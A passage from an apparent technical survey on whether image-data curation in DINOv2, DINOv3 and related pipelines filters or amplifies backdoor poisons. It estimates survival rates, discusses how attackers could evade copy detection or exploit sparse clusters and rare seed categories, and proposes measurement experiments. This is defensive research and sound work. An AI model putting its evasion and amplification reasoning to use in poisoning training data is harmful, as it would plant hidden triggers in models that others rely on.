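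Deduplication should likewise remove some accidental patterns and miss others. The 798 birthday cake pictures in Conceptual Captions looked alike, so SSCD would probably reduce them to a few. It tends to merge pictures built on the same template, and Aubin and colleagues found two unrelated bar charts with a similarity of 0.92. The watermarked cartons were different photographs that shared some text, so most would probably pass the filter.

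### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run backdoor poisons for an image-only encoder through DINOv2's deduplication or measured how many would survive. The same seems true of semantic deduplication, which uses a general-purpose encoder to find and remove pictures with similar content. Gupta and Passerone list deduplication as a step in DINOv2's pipeline, but they test a separate detector, on pictures altered with adversarial noise. *DEFUSE* (August 2026) still uses the usual 650 poisons in ImageNet-100 for its image-only tests.

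The closest experiments were done on other kinds of systems. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks programs that answer questions by looking up pictures and text in a database. Its poisoned pictures came from an image generator and carried small adversarial changes. With or without a filter that removed exact duplicates, the programs gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time on one test collection and 88% on another. One would expect this result from exact hashing, and it provides little evidence about SSCD.

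A filter aimed at repetition did much better on text. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that spreads fragments of a copyrighted text over many training samples, so that a language model learns to reproduce it. The attacker has to use each fragment several times, so the paper proposes a defense that looks for shared fragments. The defense gives each sample a score x, the largest number for which at least x of its fragments appear in at least x other samples. Against the stronger versions of the attack, removing high-scoring samples eliminated more than 85% of the poisons and less than 20% of the clean samples. For comparison, one step of DINOv2's deduplication, the search for copies within the pool, removed about 15% of the pictures.

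*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested whether an attack that teaches a model to suggest insecure code works without repetition. The original poisons were slightly modified versions of a limited number of code files. The researchers rebuilt them from different combinations of functions, so hardly any were near-duplicates. The attack still worked on a 350-million-parameter model, though less often. The researchers doubt that the lack of repetition caused the drop, because the new files also combined functions in unusual ways. An equivalent test for images would replace three source dogs with hundreds while keeping the number of poisons fixed.

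An experiment on images would take little compute, because it needs no encoder training. Researchers could make 650 poisons with each published attack, mix them into a few million web pictures, run SSCD with DINOv2's thresholds and count the poisons that survive. A follow-up could train encoders on the survivors to test whether the attack still works.

### Can an attacker evade the filter?

Carlini and Terzis argue that deduplication would do little to stop attackers. Their attack on one chosen picture repeats that picture with many different captions, so removing exact duplicates would leave a single copy. But adding a tiny amount of random noise, they note, makes every copy different without weakening the attack. In their view, cleaning programs are meant to remove obvious errors, not to provide security.

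They expect better detectors to fail too, because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures with small changes computed to mislead them. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that have already worked on perceptual hashes. In some, nearly invisible changes hid pictures from Apple's NeuralHash, and others evaded PDQ and PhotoDNA, two hashes for recognizing known pictures. SSCD's code and DINOv2's thresholds are public, so secrecy doesn't protect this filter either.

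The argument is a convincing warning against relying on deduplication, but it doesn't show that deduplication is useless. The random noise that defeats exact hashing shouldn't defeat SSCD. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, all the methods were almost perfectly robust to compression, rescaling and changes of color and brightness. An attacker would have to design changes specifically to mislead the detector, and those changes would have to survive any resizing and compression by the website.

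The attacker also has to prepare the pictures before knowing which detector and threshold a future team will choose. To curate data for LingBot-Vision, Fu and colleagues followed DINOv2's method, but they don't give their thresholds. A change that gets a picture past one version of the filter may not get it past another.

Evading a copy detector might also weaken the poison. CorruptEncoder works because the encoder trains on many images that pair the same few dogs with the trigger. Changes that hide this repetition from a copy detector may also make the encoder's representations of the dogs less similar. But copy detectors and encoders learn to respond to different features, so an attacker may be able to fool the detector without much changing how the encoder represents the dogs. Nobody has measured this trade-off for SSCD and an image-only encoder.

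An attacker can also avoid copy detection by using 650 different photographs. These aren't copies by SSCD's definition, so even a perfect copy detector should not flag them. This takes more source images but no more technical skill, and pictures of most targets are easy to get.

### Economy against survival

Attacks that need few target pictures reuse each one in many poisons, and deduplication removes such repeats. If the filter reduces all the poisons made from one target picture to a single image, an attack can keep at most one poison per target picture. CorruptEncoder would go from 650 poisons to 3, and PoisonedEncoder from 500 to 50. The original patch attack and Noisy Alignment use a different target picture for each poison, so they could keep nearly all their poisons if the pictures were new to the pool.

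Reusing the rest of the picture can cause the same problem. Noisy Alignment needs at least about 200 pictures of other things for 2,500 composites. An attacker who used only that many would repeat each one about 12 times, which would give the filter another way to link the composites.

This conflict is sharper at web scale. Even the low estimate of 11,000 poisons for the largest part of the DINOv3 data would mean using each of three source pictures about 3,700 times. If the pipeline removes copies as DINOv2's did, the attacker would probably need thousands of different pictures of the target, and CorruptEncoder would lose its main advantage over the older attacks.

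## Retrieval from seed images: filter or amplifier

After deduplication, Oquab and colleagues had 744 million web pictures left, and they kept at most 125 million of them for training. They chose pictures that resembled those in trusted datasets, known as seed sets, such as ImageNet. A poisoned picture that got through deduplication would therefore also have to resemble something in a seed set to enter the training set.

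Developers have a good reason to select pictures this way. Oquab and colleagues trained one encoder on the finished dataset and another on 142 million random pictures from the same source. On iNaturalist 2018, a species-recognition test that wasn't one of the seed sets, the encoder trained on the finished dataset got 82.3% right, compared with 68.0% for the other. The encoder trained on random pictures did slightly better on only one of the seven tests, which involved outlining objects.

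### How the pipeline chooses pictures

The pipeline first computed an embedding for every seed image and every web image, using an older self-supervised network trained on ImageNet-22k, the version of ImageNet with 14.2 million images. The next step depended on the size of the seed set.

For seed sets with more than a million pictures, the pipeline took each seed's nearest neighbors in the pool. It took 4 per seed for ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks (photographs of famous places). It took 32 per seed for ImageNet-1k, the standard version with 1.3 million training pictures, because Oquab and colleagues wanted these pictures to be a core part of the dataset.

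For smaller seed sets, the pipeline grouped the pool into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures. If more than three seeds from one set fell into the same cluster, it picked 10,000 web pictures from that cluster, up to 1 million per seed set. A picture could be picked this way without being especially close to any one seed.

| Part of DINOv2's training set | Seeds | Pictures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
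| ImageNet-22k, added directly | – | 14.2 million | 10% |
| Google Landmarks and Mapillary street scenes, added directly | – | 3.0 million | 2% |
| Neighbors of ImageNet-22k, 4 per seed | 14.2 million | 56.8 million | 40% |
| Neighbors of ImageNet-1k, 32 per seed | 1.3 million | 41.0 million | 29% |
| Neighbors of Google Landmarks, 4 per seed | 1.6 million | 6.3 million | 4% |
| Clusters around 21 smaller seed sets | 0.6 million | 20.8 million | 15% |
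| Total | | 142.1 million | 100% |

ImageNet and the web pictures chosen because they resemble it make up 79% of the dataset. The 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k alone account for 41 million of those web pictures.

### From zero to 5.2

If the pipeline selects none of the poisons, the enrichment factor E is 0 and the attack is over. If it selects all of them, their fraction of the dataset rises by a factor of 744/142.1, or about 5.2. In between,

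E = 5.2 × (share of the poisons that the pipeline selects).

The attacker breaks even when the pipeline selects 19% of the poisons. An average web picture had at most a 17% chance of selection, which gives an E of about 0.9. E is slightly below 1 because 17 million pictures in the final dataset didn't come from the pool.

In the best case for the attacker, 650 poisons would get through both deduplication and retrieval, and their share would rise from one picture in 2 million to one in about 219,000. That is still about 1,100 times lower than the 0.5% in the laboratory's Rottweiler experiment. Retrieval would matter more to an attacker who already had thousands of poisons in the pool, since a factor of 5.2 could then decide whether the attack works.

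### Competition for places

A seed's nearest neighbors are the closest pictures available, however close or distant they are. If k is the number of neighbors per seed, a poison p gets in through a seed s when

sim(p, s) > sim(x_k, s),

where x_k is the kth closest of all the other pictures in the pool. Oquab and colleagues don't mention any minimum similarity. The same poison could therefore get in easily for a rare subject and fail for a common one.

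The Rottweiler category has about 1,300 seeds in ImageNet-1k, and each seed retrieves 32 web pictures, so the category has about 41,600 places. ImageNet-22k adds few places, because it contains largely the same Rottweiler photographs and their 4 nearest neighbors are already among the 32. The next table applies these numbers to poisons that resemble the seeds about as closely as ordinary photographs of the category do. It assumes that only pictures of the category take these places and that no picture takes more than one, so the figures are upper limits for such poisons.

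| Natural pictures of the category in the pool | Poisons selected | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | up to 100% | up to 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 42% | 2.2 |
| 218,000 | 19% | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 4% | 0.2 |
| 7.4 million (1% of the pool, as in ImageNet-100) | 0.6% | 0.03 |

Retrieval is therefore likely to filter out most poisons aimed at common subjects. It is also likely to amplify attacks on rare subjects that have seed images, and rare subjects were already the more realistic targets.

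The poisons' share within the category would hardly change, however, because the clean Rottweilers go through the same selection. With 20,000 natural pictures and 650 poisons, it would be 3.1% before retrieval and 3.0% after it, once the clean seeds join the dataset. If success depends on this share, retrieval helps the attacker little even when it multiplies the poisons' overall fraction by five.

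### Whether the trigger gets in the way

The analysis so far assumes that the trigger doesn't affect the embedding. In the simplified model of a picture made of two unrelated parts, a patch with weight w multiplies the picture's similarity to a seed by √(1 − w). A patch with a weight of 5% would reduce a similarity of 0.80 to 0.78. This drop is small, but if the 32nd neighbor has a similarity of 0.79, the pipeline selects the picture without the patch and rejects it with the patch.

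Nobody has published how much such a patch affects the retrieval network. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) found that adding small logos to pictures hardly changed how well CLIP matched them to their captions, but retrieval uses a different network and compares pictures with seed images.

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment both combine the target with something unrelated, and such composite pictures should be retrieved less often. If the target has half the weight, a similarity to the seed of 0.80 falls to 0.57, and many ordinary photographs of a common subject would be closer. The unrelated half might match another seed, but it would have the same disadvantage. Retrieval may therefore filter out more of the poisons from the attacks that do best in the laboratory than from the original patch attack. This prediction comes from a very simple model, and real embeddings of pictures with several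 objects could behave differently.

### Getting in through a cluster

With the smaller seed sets, a poisoned picture only has to land in the right cluster. Its chance of entering the final dataset then depends mostly on how many other clusters the same seed set brought in. The seeds from Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs, brought in 2.75 million pictures from 275 clusters, and the limit reduced these to 1 million. If Oquab and colleagues dropped the rest at random, a picture picked from its cluster had a 36% chance of staying.

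| Seed set | Clusters | Pictures before the limit | Chance of staying | Highest enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 106 | 1.06 million | 94% | 4.9 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 130 | 1.30 million | 77% | 4.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 275 | 2.75 million | 36% | 1.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 722 | 7.22 million | 14% | 0.7 |
| Food-101 | 2,167 | 21.67 million | 5% | 0.2 |
| Met (museum objects) | 6,286 | 62.86 million | 1.6% | 0.08 |

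This route can amplify poisons near the flower, bird and pet seeds, but it filters out those near cars, food and museum objects. A poisoned photograph of a sports car that this route excludes might still get in by another, as one of the 32 nearest neighbors of an ImageNet-1k seed.

Small shifts caused by a trigger should matter less within a cluster, since the pipeline doesn't rank the images there by similarity. A trigger would have to move an image into a different cluster to make a difference.

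### Pictures that several seeds have in common

The limit of 5.2 assumes that each picture appears once in the final dataset, which may not be true. One web photograph can be a nearest neighbor of several seeds, which Oquab and colleagues call a collision. They found that the retrieved pictures still looked suitable with many more than 4 neighbors per seed, but chose 4 because larger numbers caused more collisions. For ImageNet-1k, however, they used 32.

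Yet the paper's composition table lists exactly 4 or 32 times as many retrieved pictures as seeds, and its rows add up to the published total of 142,109,386 with nothing subtracted for repeats. Either the table counts some pictures more than once, or the pipeline replaced each repeat with the next closest picture, but the paper doesn't specify which.

The overlap between the two versions of ImageNet makes repeats more likely. A photograph in both has the same nearest neighbors each time, so the two retrievals should have about 5 million selections in common (1.28 million photographs × 4 neighbors). The figures for the smaller seed sets are also suspiciously round. Before the limit is applied, every one is a multiple of 10,000, although an average cluster would contain only about 7,400 pictures if the clustering used the pool of 744 million. But the chosen clusters could have been larger than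 average, and according to the table's caption, these are the actual numbers of retrieved pictures.

If the team removed repeats before training, the real dataset had fewer than 142 million pictures and the limit was higher. For instance, if a third of the retrieved entries were repeats, about 100 million different pictures would remain and the limit would be 7.4. If the repeats stayed in, a poisoned picture selected through ten seeds would appear ten times in each pass over the data, and its weight in training would rise by a factor of about 52.

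Collisions are not spread evenly across images. In a high-dimensional space, some points, called hubs, are nearest neighbors of a disproportionate number of other points (*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, 2026). According to *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), hubs arise naturally in dense central regions, but people can also construct them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* cites a text-to-image retrieval experiment in which one artificial hub was the top result for 84% of the test queries.

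That experiment shows that selection by nearest neighbors isn't a security check. It isn't direct evidence about DINOv2, though, because DINOv2's seeds are pictures. Also, an artificial hub would be a single picture, and an encoder may learn less from one picture repeated many times than from many different ones.

### Favored categories and forbidden copies

Most laboratory attacks took their targets from ImageNet. All ten categories that Saha and colleagues attacked are in ImageNet-1k, so the pipeline adds 32 web pictures for each seed image of a Rottweiler, goose or gas mask. Because the pipeline uses public seed sets, it favors the same categories that attack researchers use, which makes the laboratory choice of targets realistic in this one respect.

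The pictures are less realistic. A patched copy of an ImageNet photograph would be extremely close to its own seed, but the comparison with evaluation datasets should already have removed it. A successful poison has to resemble a seed in content without being an edited copy of one. These requirements don't conflict, because the pipeline measures them with separate networks.

The main text and the appendix of *DINOv2* differ on whether the team also discarded copies of training pictures. If it did, the enrichment factor for the 650 patched ImageNet photographs would be about 0, and they would be harmless. If it didn't, a patched training photograph that got through the search for copies within the pool would probably be the nearest neighbor of its own original, and its factor would be close to the maximum of 5.2.

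CIFAR's role is also unclear. The paper lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as datasets the team used to retrieve pictures, but neither appears in the composition table.

Retrieval is more of an obstacle for subjects outside the seed sets, although ImageNet-22k leaves out few everyday subjects. It has about 22,000 categories averaging about 650 pictures each, which gives a typical category about 2,600 places among the retrieved pictures. There might be no seed resembling a new product or an unusual medical device that an attacker wanted to target. The poisons would then be retrieved only if they happened to be among the closest pictures to a seed of something else, or shared a cluster with such seeds.

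Retrieval could also amplify accidental patterns in the seed images. For example, ImageNet's 570 or so watermarked photographs of cartons together account for some 18,000 retrieval slots. If the retrieval network responds to the watermark text, many of the web pictures it selects for these seeds will have similar text.

### Later pipelines

Retrieval from seed images is still in use. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues described how they selected LingBot-Vision's training data from about 2 billion web pictures. Their seeds included both versions of ImageNet, Google Landmarks, Mapillary and twenty other public datasets. The final set had 160.75 million pictures, about 143 million of them from retrieval. Reducing 2 billion pictures to that size could raise the fraction of poisons by a factor of at most 12.4.

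This pipeline is easier to predict from outside because the seeds and the network that computed the embeddings, a smaller version of DINOv2, are both public. An outsider could estimate how close a picture is to the seeds, but couldn't tell which other pictures in the private pool are closer.

Fu and colleagues also mention removing duplicates after retrieval, whereas DINOv2's pipeline removed them before. Several copies of one picture could therefore take up places among the images retrieved for a seed and later be reduced to one, leaving fewer places for other pictures. Fu and colleagues don't say whether they removed copies of the seeds. If they didn't, patched ImageNet photographs would be among the pictures most likely to enter the dataset.

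For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used a similar retrieval method to build part of the data, but they don't give that part's size, so its limit can't be calculated. Their tests suggest retrieval will stay in use for some time. In a shorter training run, an encoder trained only on retrieved pictures scored 86.0% on a newer iNaturalist test, while one trained on the raw pool scored 70.1%.

### What other selection methods did to poisons

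No published experiment appears to have run poisoned images through a retrieval step like this one. Gupta and Passerone warn that attackers could exploit DINOv2's pipeline, but their tests didn't include retrieval.

The nearest laboratory equivalent, *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), used labeled pictures. It tested whether automatic rules could pick a clean subset from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Two of the rules chose the 100 pictures closest to the center of each category. One defined the center as the average of the category's pixels, and the other as a typical picture reconstructed from a network trained on the poisoned data. The enrichment factors in brackets follow from the published results for the target category.

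| Attack | Poisons before selection | Closest to the pixel average | Closest to the reconstructed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 17% | 8% (0.5) | 7% (0.4) |
| BadNets backdoor | 33% | 37% (1.1) | 38% (1.1) |
| Feature collision | 10% | 10% (1.0) | 27% (2.7) |
| Narcissus backdoor | 10% | 10% (1.0) | 100% (10) |

Choosing pictures for their closeness to a center that looks trustworthy can therefore filter out poisons, leave their share unchanged or select only poisons. The Narcissus result is the most alarming because the attack changes only the pictures and leaves the labels correct. But the network used to reconstruct the picture had already been trained on the poisons, which may have pulled the center toward them. DINOv2's retrieval network was trained only on ImageNet-22k, so the poisons in the web pool couldn't have influenced it.

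Text pipelines have had much milder effects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran poisons from three published attacks on text and code models through the filters, along with their clean originals. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points in either direction. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of natural comments. These filters mostly assess documents one at a time, so the results don't rule out a large effect when images compete for places near a seed.

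### Measuring the enrichment factor

Pairing each poison with its clean original would work well for pictures too. Researchers could take 1,000 new photographs, one for each ImageNet-1k category, add a trigger patch to a copy of each, and run the two versions through the retrieval separately. The difference in selection rates would show the effect of the trigger. Comparing the unpatched versions with ordinary web pictures would show how much the choice of subject affects selection. Using one photograph per category would keep the poisons from displacing one another in the retrieval results.

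With 1,000 poisons, a selection rate near the break-even point of 19% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Composites would need their own test, with both source pictures as controls. The researchers should also record how many seeds select each poison, so they can calculate the factor with and without repeats.

The work doesn't require training an encoder. DINOv2's deduplication and retrieval took less than two days on 160 GPUs, or under 7,700 GPU-hours. If computing time is roughly proportional to the number of images, a pool one hundredth the size would take fewer than 80 GPU-hours.

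A smaller pool would bias the result, however. Retrieving 32 neighbors for every ImageNet-1k seed would create 41 million places for 7.4 million pictures, so almost any picture could get in. Using one hundredth of the seeds would restore the ratio, but their neighbors would still be less similar to them than in the full pool, so a poison could more easily be retrieved. Running the test at several pool sizes would show how quickly the poison's advantage shrinks as the pool grows.

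## Cluster-balanced sampling: filter or amplifier

Meta selected the largest part of DINOv3's data by sorting the whole raw pool into clusters of similar pictures, without using seed images, and taking roughly equal numbers from each cluster. This removes most pictures from crowded clusters but keeps most or all of those in sparse ones, so whether a poisoned picture stays in the data depends mainly on how crowded its cluster is.

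In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) developed the method because encoders learn poorly from unbalanced data. When they made ImageNet increasingly unbalanced, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 57.0%. An encoder trained on 100 million pictures, selected by balancing a pool of 743 million web pictures, scored 80.6% on iNaturalist 2018, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the whole pool.

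### Clustering the clusters

The method builds on k-means, a standard algorithm that divides embeddings into k clusters. Each cluster's center is the average of its members, and the algorithm searches for centers that minimize the total squared distance between the pictures and their nearest centers. Taking the same number of pictures from each cluster balances the data only if every subject fills the same number of clusters, and in the web pool, 300 of 10,000 clusters showed websites.

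Vo and colleagues explain this with 5,004 points on a line: 5,000 between 0.9 and 1.1, two at 2 and two at 3. A person asked for three clusters would put the centers at 1, 2 and 3, for a total squared distance of 16.7. K-means instead splits the 5,000 points into two clusters and merges the other four into one, which lowers the total to about 5 (the paper gives 6.0). It splits common subjects and merges rare ones in the same way.

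Their solution is to run k-means again on the centers. A center counts once whether it stands for ten pictures or a thousand, so crowded regions have less influence in the second round. If p is the density of pictures in a region and d the number of dimensions, the density of centers after T rounds is roughly proportional to

p^((d/(d+2))^T).

The exponent shrinks with every round, and the centers would be spread evenly if it reached zero. Because each level has far fewer points than the one below, the researchers also added resampling. They take the few points closest to each center, run k-means on only those points, and reassign all the points to the new centers. They can repeat this many times without running out of points.

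The formula doesn't guarantee much balance, though. If one region starts out 1,000 times as crowded as another, the 31 rounds used in the four-level version would reduce that ratio to 1.4 in 20 dimensions, but only to about 660 in 1,000 dimensions. Embeddings have around 1,000 dimensions, but pictures probably vary in far fewer independent ways. In tests with a smaller network, the extra levels did help, raising accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 from 70.1% with one level to 75.7% with four.

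### A quota for each cluster

After clustering, the program chooses a quota n, the most pictures it will take from any one cluster. If N is here the number of pictures wanted and s_j is the size of cluster j, it picks the whole number n that minimizes

|N − Σ min(n, s_j)|.

The program keeps every picture in clusters smaller than n. For example, to choose 100 pictures from clusters of 900, 90 and 10, it sets n to 45 and takes 45, 45 and 10. A poisoned picture's chance of being kept is 5% in the largest cluster, 50% in the middle one and 100% in the smallest. The pool shrinks tenfold, so the enrichment factors are 0.5, 5 and 10.

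If an attacker adds 90 poisons to the smallest cluster, the cluster grows to 100 pictures and the quota falls to 33. About 30 of the 33 pictures taken from that cluster are then poisons. The quota limits how many poisons a cluster can contribute, but with random sampling, poisons make up about the same share of the sampled pictures as of the whole cluster.

When clusters have several levels, the program divides N among the top-level clusters, then divides each cluster's share among its subclusters by the same rule, and does the same at every level below. Vo and colleagues call this hierarchical sampling. In the simpler flat version, the program draws pictures at random from each top-level cluster.

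### Seventeen billion pictures in five levels

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2 to embed the roughly 17 billion Instagram pictures, then clustered the embeddings in five levels. The averages in the table are calculated from their published totals.

| Level | Clusters | Average pictures per cluster | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (top) | 25,000 | 680,000 | 68,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 170,000 | 17,000 |
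| 3 | 800,000 | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 8 million | 2,100 | 210 |
| 1 (lowest) | 200 million | 85 | 8 |

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 poisons, or one picture in 17 million. If they all fall into a single lowest-level cluster with an average quota, the program keeps about 8 of them, and the enrichment factor is about 0.08. If they are scattered over sparse clusters that the program keeps whole, all 1,000 remain and make up one picture in 1.7 million, so the factor is about 10.

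Sampling removes poisons that show something very common almost as often as those in a single cluster. Nine of the 50 largest clusters in the pool that Vo and colleagues used showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. These nine held more than 35 million pictures, about 5% of the pool. Sampling kept around 600,000 of them, which made up 0.6% of the finished dataset, so their share of the data fell by a factor of about eight. If the share of indoor scenes fell by the same factor in DINOv3's pool, about 13 of 1,000 poisons hidden among them would survive.

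Hierarchical sampling can keep most pictures of a rare subject even inside a crowded top-level cluster. For example, a cluster of 6.8 million dog pictures might have a quota of 68,000 and four subclusters, one of which holds 20,000 pictures of a rare breed. Flat sampling would keep about 1% of the rare breed's pictures. Hierarchical sampling would split the quota evenly, taking about 17,000 pictures from each subcluster, and so keep about 85% of the rare breed's pictures.

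| Where the 1,000 poisons fall | Number that survive | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|
| One lowest-level cluster with an average quota | 8 | 0.08 |
| Very common scenes, such as bedrooms | 13 | 0.13 |
| Twelve average lowest-level clusters | 100 | 1 |
| A rare breed within a crowded dog cluster | 840 | 8.5 |
| Sparse clusters that the program takes whole | 1,000 | 10 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the clusters and quotas are as described and that the trigger doesn't change a picture's chances within its cluster. The third row is there because k-means tends to split large groups. A thousand poisons would stay in one cluster only if they looked so alike that splitting them would barely reduce the total distance to the cluster centres.

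By the low estimate, an attacker would need 11,000 poisons in the finished set to match the original Rottweiler attack. That would require only 11,000 in the pool if all of them landed in sparse clusters, about 110,000 at the average survival rate, and about 870,000 among common indoor scenes. Even in the best case for the attacker, the 11,000 would be only about one picture in 150,000.

Cluster-balanced sampling, like retrieval from seed images, hardly changes the within-category share as long as poisons and clean pictures of the target are in the same clusters.

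### Where a trigger puts a picture

Poisoned and clean pictures share clusters only if the trigger has little effect on the embedding. *DeDe* (2024), a method for detecting triggered pictures, assumes in its formal setup that a clean encoder gives a picture the same embedding with or without the trigger. In that case, only the picture's subject matters for curation. The assumption is not exact, since a visible patch must shift the embedding a little, but it is probably close to the truth for a faint trigger.

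Work on sound recordings also suggests that clustering can miss a weak signal. In *MarineSet*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to underwater recordings. They worried that clustering alone might miss recordings of ships, because ship noise can be hard to tell from the background, so they used ship-tracking data to find those recordings separately. A faint trigger might likewise have too little effect for the poisons to form their own clusters.

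At the other extreme, a trigger that dominates the embedding would group all the poisoned images together whatever else they showed, and the quota would remove most of them. The same could happen to composites built from a few cut-out dogs if copy detection missed them.

A trigger of medium strength might suit an attacker best, because it could separate the poisons from clean pictures of the same subject without gathering all the poisons together. An average level-2 cluster has 2,125 pictures, 25 lowest-level clusters and 211 places. If 20 poisons form one of those 25 clusters, they make up 0.9% of the level-2 cluster's pictures before balancing. Each lowest-level cluster gets about 8 places, so balancing raises the poisons' share more than fourfold, to about 4%.

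The way the program picks pictures within a cluster also matters. Vo and colleagues compared picking at random, picking those closest to the center and picking those farthest from it. Random choice worked best, closely followed by picking those closest to the center. With random choice, an odd-looking poison has the same chance of being picked as its neighbors. Choosing pictures near the center, as Hummel and colleagues did with their recordings, would disfavor poisons on the edge of a cluster but favor any that dominated it. The method does not check pictures for quality, which Vo and colleagues list as a limitation.

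No published study appears to have tested this kind of sampling on poisoned images, so it is unknown which of these cases is typical. The code is public, and the paired test suggested for retrieval, with patched and unpatched versions of the same photographs, would work here too.

### Sparse clusters run out

Balancing is far from perfect in practice. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 350 million small images cut from microscope slides of human tissue. Two kinds of image made up about two-thirds of the collection. A selected subset of 10% covered the full variety but was still somewhat unbalanced. Any subset larger than 1% was significantly unbalanced, because the smallest top-level clusters had run out of images.

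When one of those small clusters runs out, the program has taken every picture in it, including any poison, which is the best possible outcome for an attacker. DINOv3's main set also contains about 10% of its pool, so many of its clusters may have run out too. At the top level, the quota is at least the average of 68,000, so any top-level cluster with fewer pictures was kept whole.

The real quota was probably higher, because clusters too small to fill it leave room for more pictures from the large ones. If the nine indoor-scene clusters were top-level ones, they kept about 67,000 pictures each, nearly seven times the dataset's average of 10,000. At most 1,500 clusters could have filled a quota that large in a set of 100 million pictures, so at least 8,500 of the 10,000 clusters must have kept all their pictures. By this estimate, every poison would survive in most clusters, though those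 clusters don't contain most of the pictures.

The pathology study also found that sampling evenly at one level of the hierarchy left the other level it examined almost as unbalanced as possible. A poisoned image's chance of being sampled therefore depends on both the level at which sampling starts and how rare the image's subject is.

To correct the remaining imbalance, Chen and colleagues filled every training batch with equal numbers of images from each top-level cluster. This raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 79.8% to 82.0%, so other teams have a reason to copy it. But it would also add a second stage of amplification. With 62 top-level clusters, as in their best version, each supplies 1.6% of every batch. Images from a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the dataset would appear 16 times as often as under random sampling, and so would any poisons among them.

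### One batch in ten from ImageNet

In DINOv3's training, a tenth of the batches contain only ImageNet-1k pictures, and the rest mix the balanced Instagram pictures, the pictures retrieved with seed images, and other public datasets. Siméoni and colleagues found that this combination worked better than either selection method alone. In shorter test runs, it scored 87.0% on iNaturalist 2021, one point more than the retrieved pictures alone and almost six more than the balanced ones.

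DINOv3's main training phase lasted a million steps with 4,096 pictures per step, or about 4.1 billion in total. Roughly 410 million of these came from ImageNet-1k, so the encoder saw each of that dataset's 1.28 million pictures about 320 times. Even if all the rest had come from the balanced set, each picture in that set would have appeared only about 2.2 times. In the laboratory, 650 poisons appeared 130,000 times in total. Matching that total in DINOv3's main phase would take at least 60,000 poisons in the balanced set.

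Clean pictures of the categories that researchers usually attack appeared very often. ImageNet's 1,300 Rottweiler photographs would have come up about 416,000 times, while 1,000 web poisons would have come up about 2,200 times, or about 0.5% of the combined total. If clean pictures of the target weaken an attack, the ImageNet batches protect those categories but not subjects that ImageNet lacks.

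They also repeat ImageNet's flaws. The roughly 570 watermarked carton photographs would have appeared about 180,000 times, more often than the patched Rottweilers in the original experiment. An accidental pattern in a small trusted dataset could therefore influence DINOv3 more than one deliberately planted in thousands of web pictures.

### Encoders that choose data for their successors

The quality of the clusters is limited by the quality of the embeddings, which come from an earlier encoder. In several recent projects, that encoder was itself trained mostly on web images.

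| Training set | Encoder used to compare pictures | What that encoder had learned from |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | an older self-supervised network | ImageNet-22k |
| Balanced set of Vo and colleagues | a network trained with DINOv2's method | ImageNet-1k |
| DINOv3, largest part | DINOv2 | 142 million pictures, mostly from the web |
| LingBot-Vision | a small DINOv2 network | the same |
| OpenLVD200M | a small DINOv3 network | knowledge passed on from the largest DINOv3 network |

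A flaw in one encoder could therefore affect which pictures the next one learns from. Vo and colleagues showed that ordinary weaknesses carry over. When they clustered their pool with a network trained on ImageNet-1k, an encoder trained on the selection got 66.4% right on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs. When the clustering network was instead trained on the raw pool, the result was 39.6%, below the 46.9% from using the raw pool without any selection.

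They regard their dependence on ImageNet as a limitation because people had to assemble it by hand. For security it is an advantage, since a stranger can't add pictures to ImageNet by posting them on the web. In another experiment, they clustered 18 million satellite images without ImageNet, using an encoder trained on the same raw pool. The selection still improved estimates of tree height. But any poisoned images in that pool could have influenced the encoder, and through it whether they were kept.

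Suppose DINOv2 had a backdoor that made it embed any image with a certain patch as a Rottweiler. When it sorted the pool for DINOv3, patched pictures of cars and furniture would land in the Rottweiler clusters. This wouldn't automatically help an attacker, because the quota would limit how many were selected, but they could crowd out real Rottweilers. In the earlier rare-breed example, 20,000 such pictures would take about half of the breed's places. Retrieval from seed images would be easier to exploit, since any patched picture might look like a close match for a Rottweiler seed.

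To build OpenLVD200M, Chaybouti and colleagues clustered 2.3 billion images with one DINOv3 network, then trained their own network to imitate the embeddings of another. If both DINOv3 networks shared a backdoor, it could affect which images the new network sees and what it learns from them. No published work appears to have found a backdoor in DINOv2 or DINOv3, so this route is only a possibility for now.

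Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor can pass from one generation of encoders to the next through the choice of data. The closest experiment is Zhou and colleagues' attack on clustering networks. Their poisoned networks grouped clean pictures well enough to pass the usual tests and failed only when the trigger was present. A team that checked its curating encoder on clean pictures might likewise miss a backdoor. The researchers also tried to remove the backdoor by training a new network to imitate the poisoned one on a small set of clean pictures. This restored much of the grouping, but the new network still responded somewhat to the trigger. However, they attacked small networks that learn to assign clusters themselves, whereas DINOv3's pipeline ran k-means on the embeddings of an already trained encoder.

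Gupta and Passerone propose checking the selected images for poisons before training starts, but their detector uses embeddings from ImageBind, another pretrained encoder, so a team using it would also have to trust ImageBind.

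## The cost of screening billions of images for poisons

Computers can inspect web-scale image data, since software that sorts billions of pictures into clusters already processes every one. The common claim that nobody can inspect such data is true only of inspection by people.

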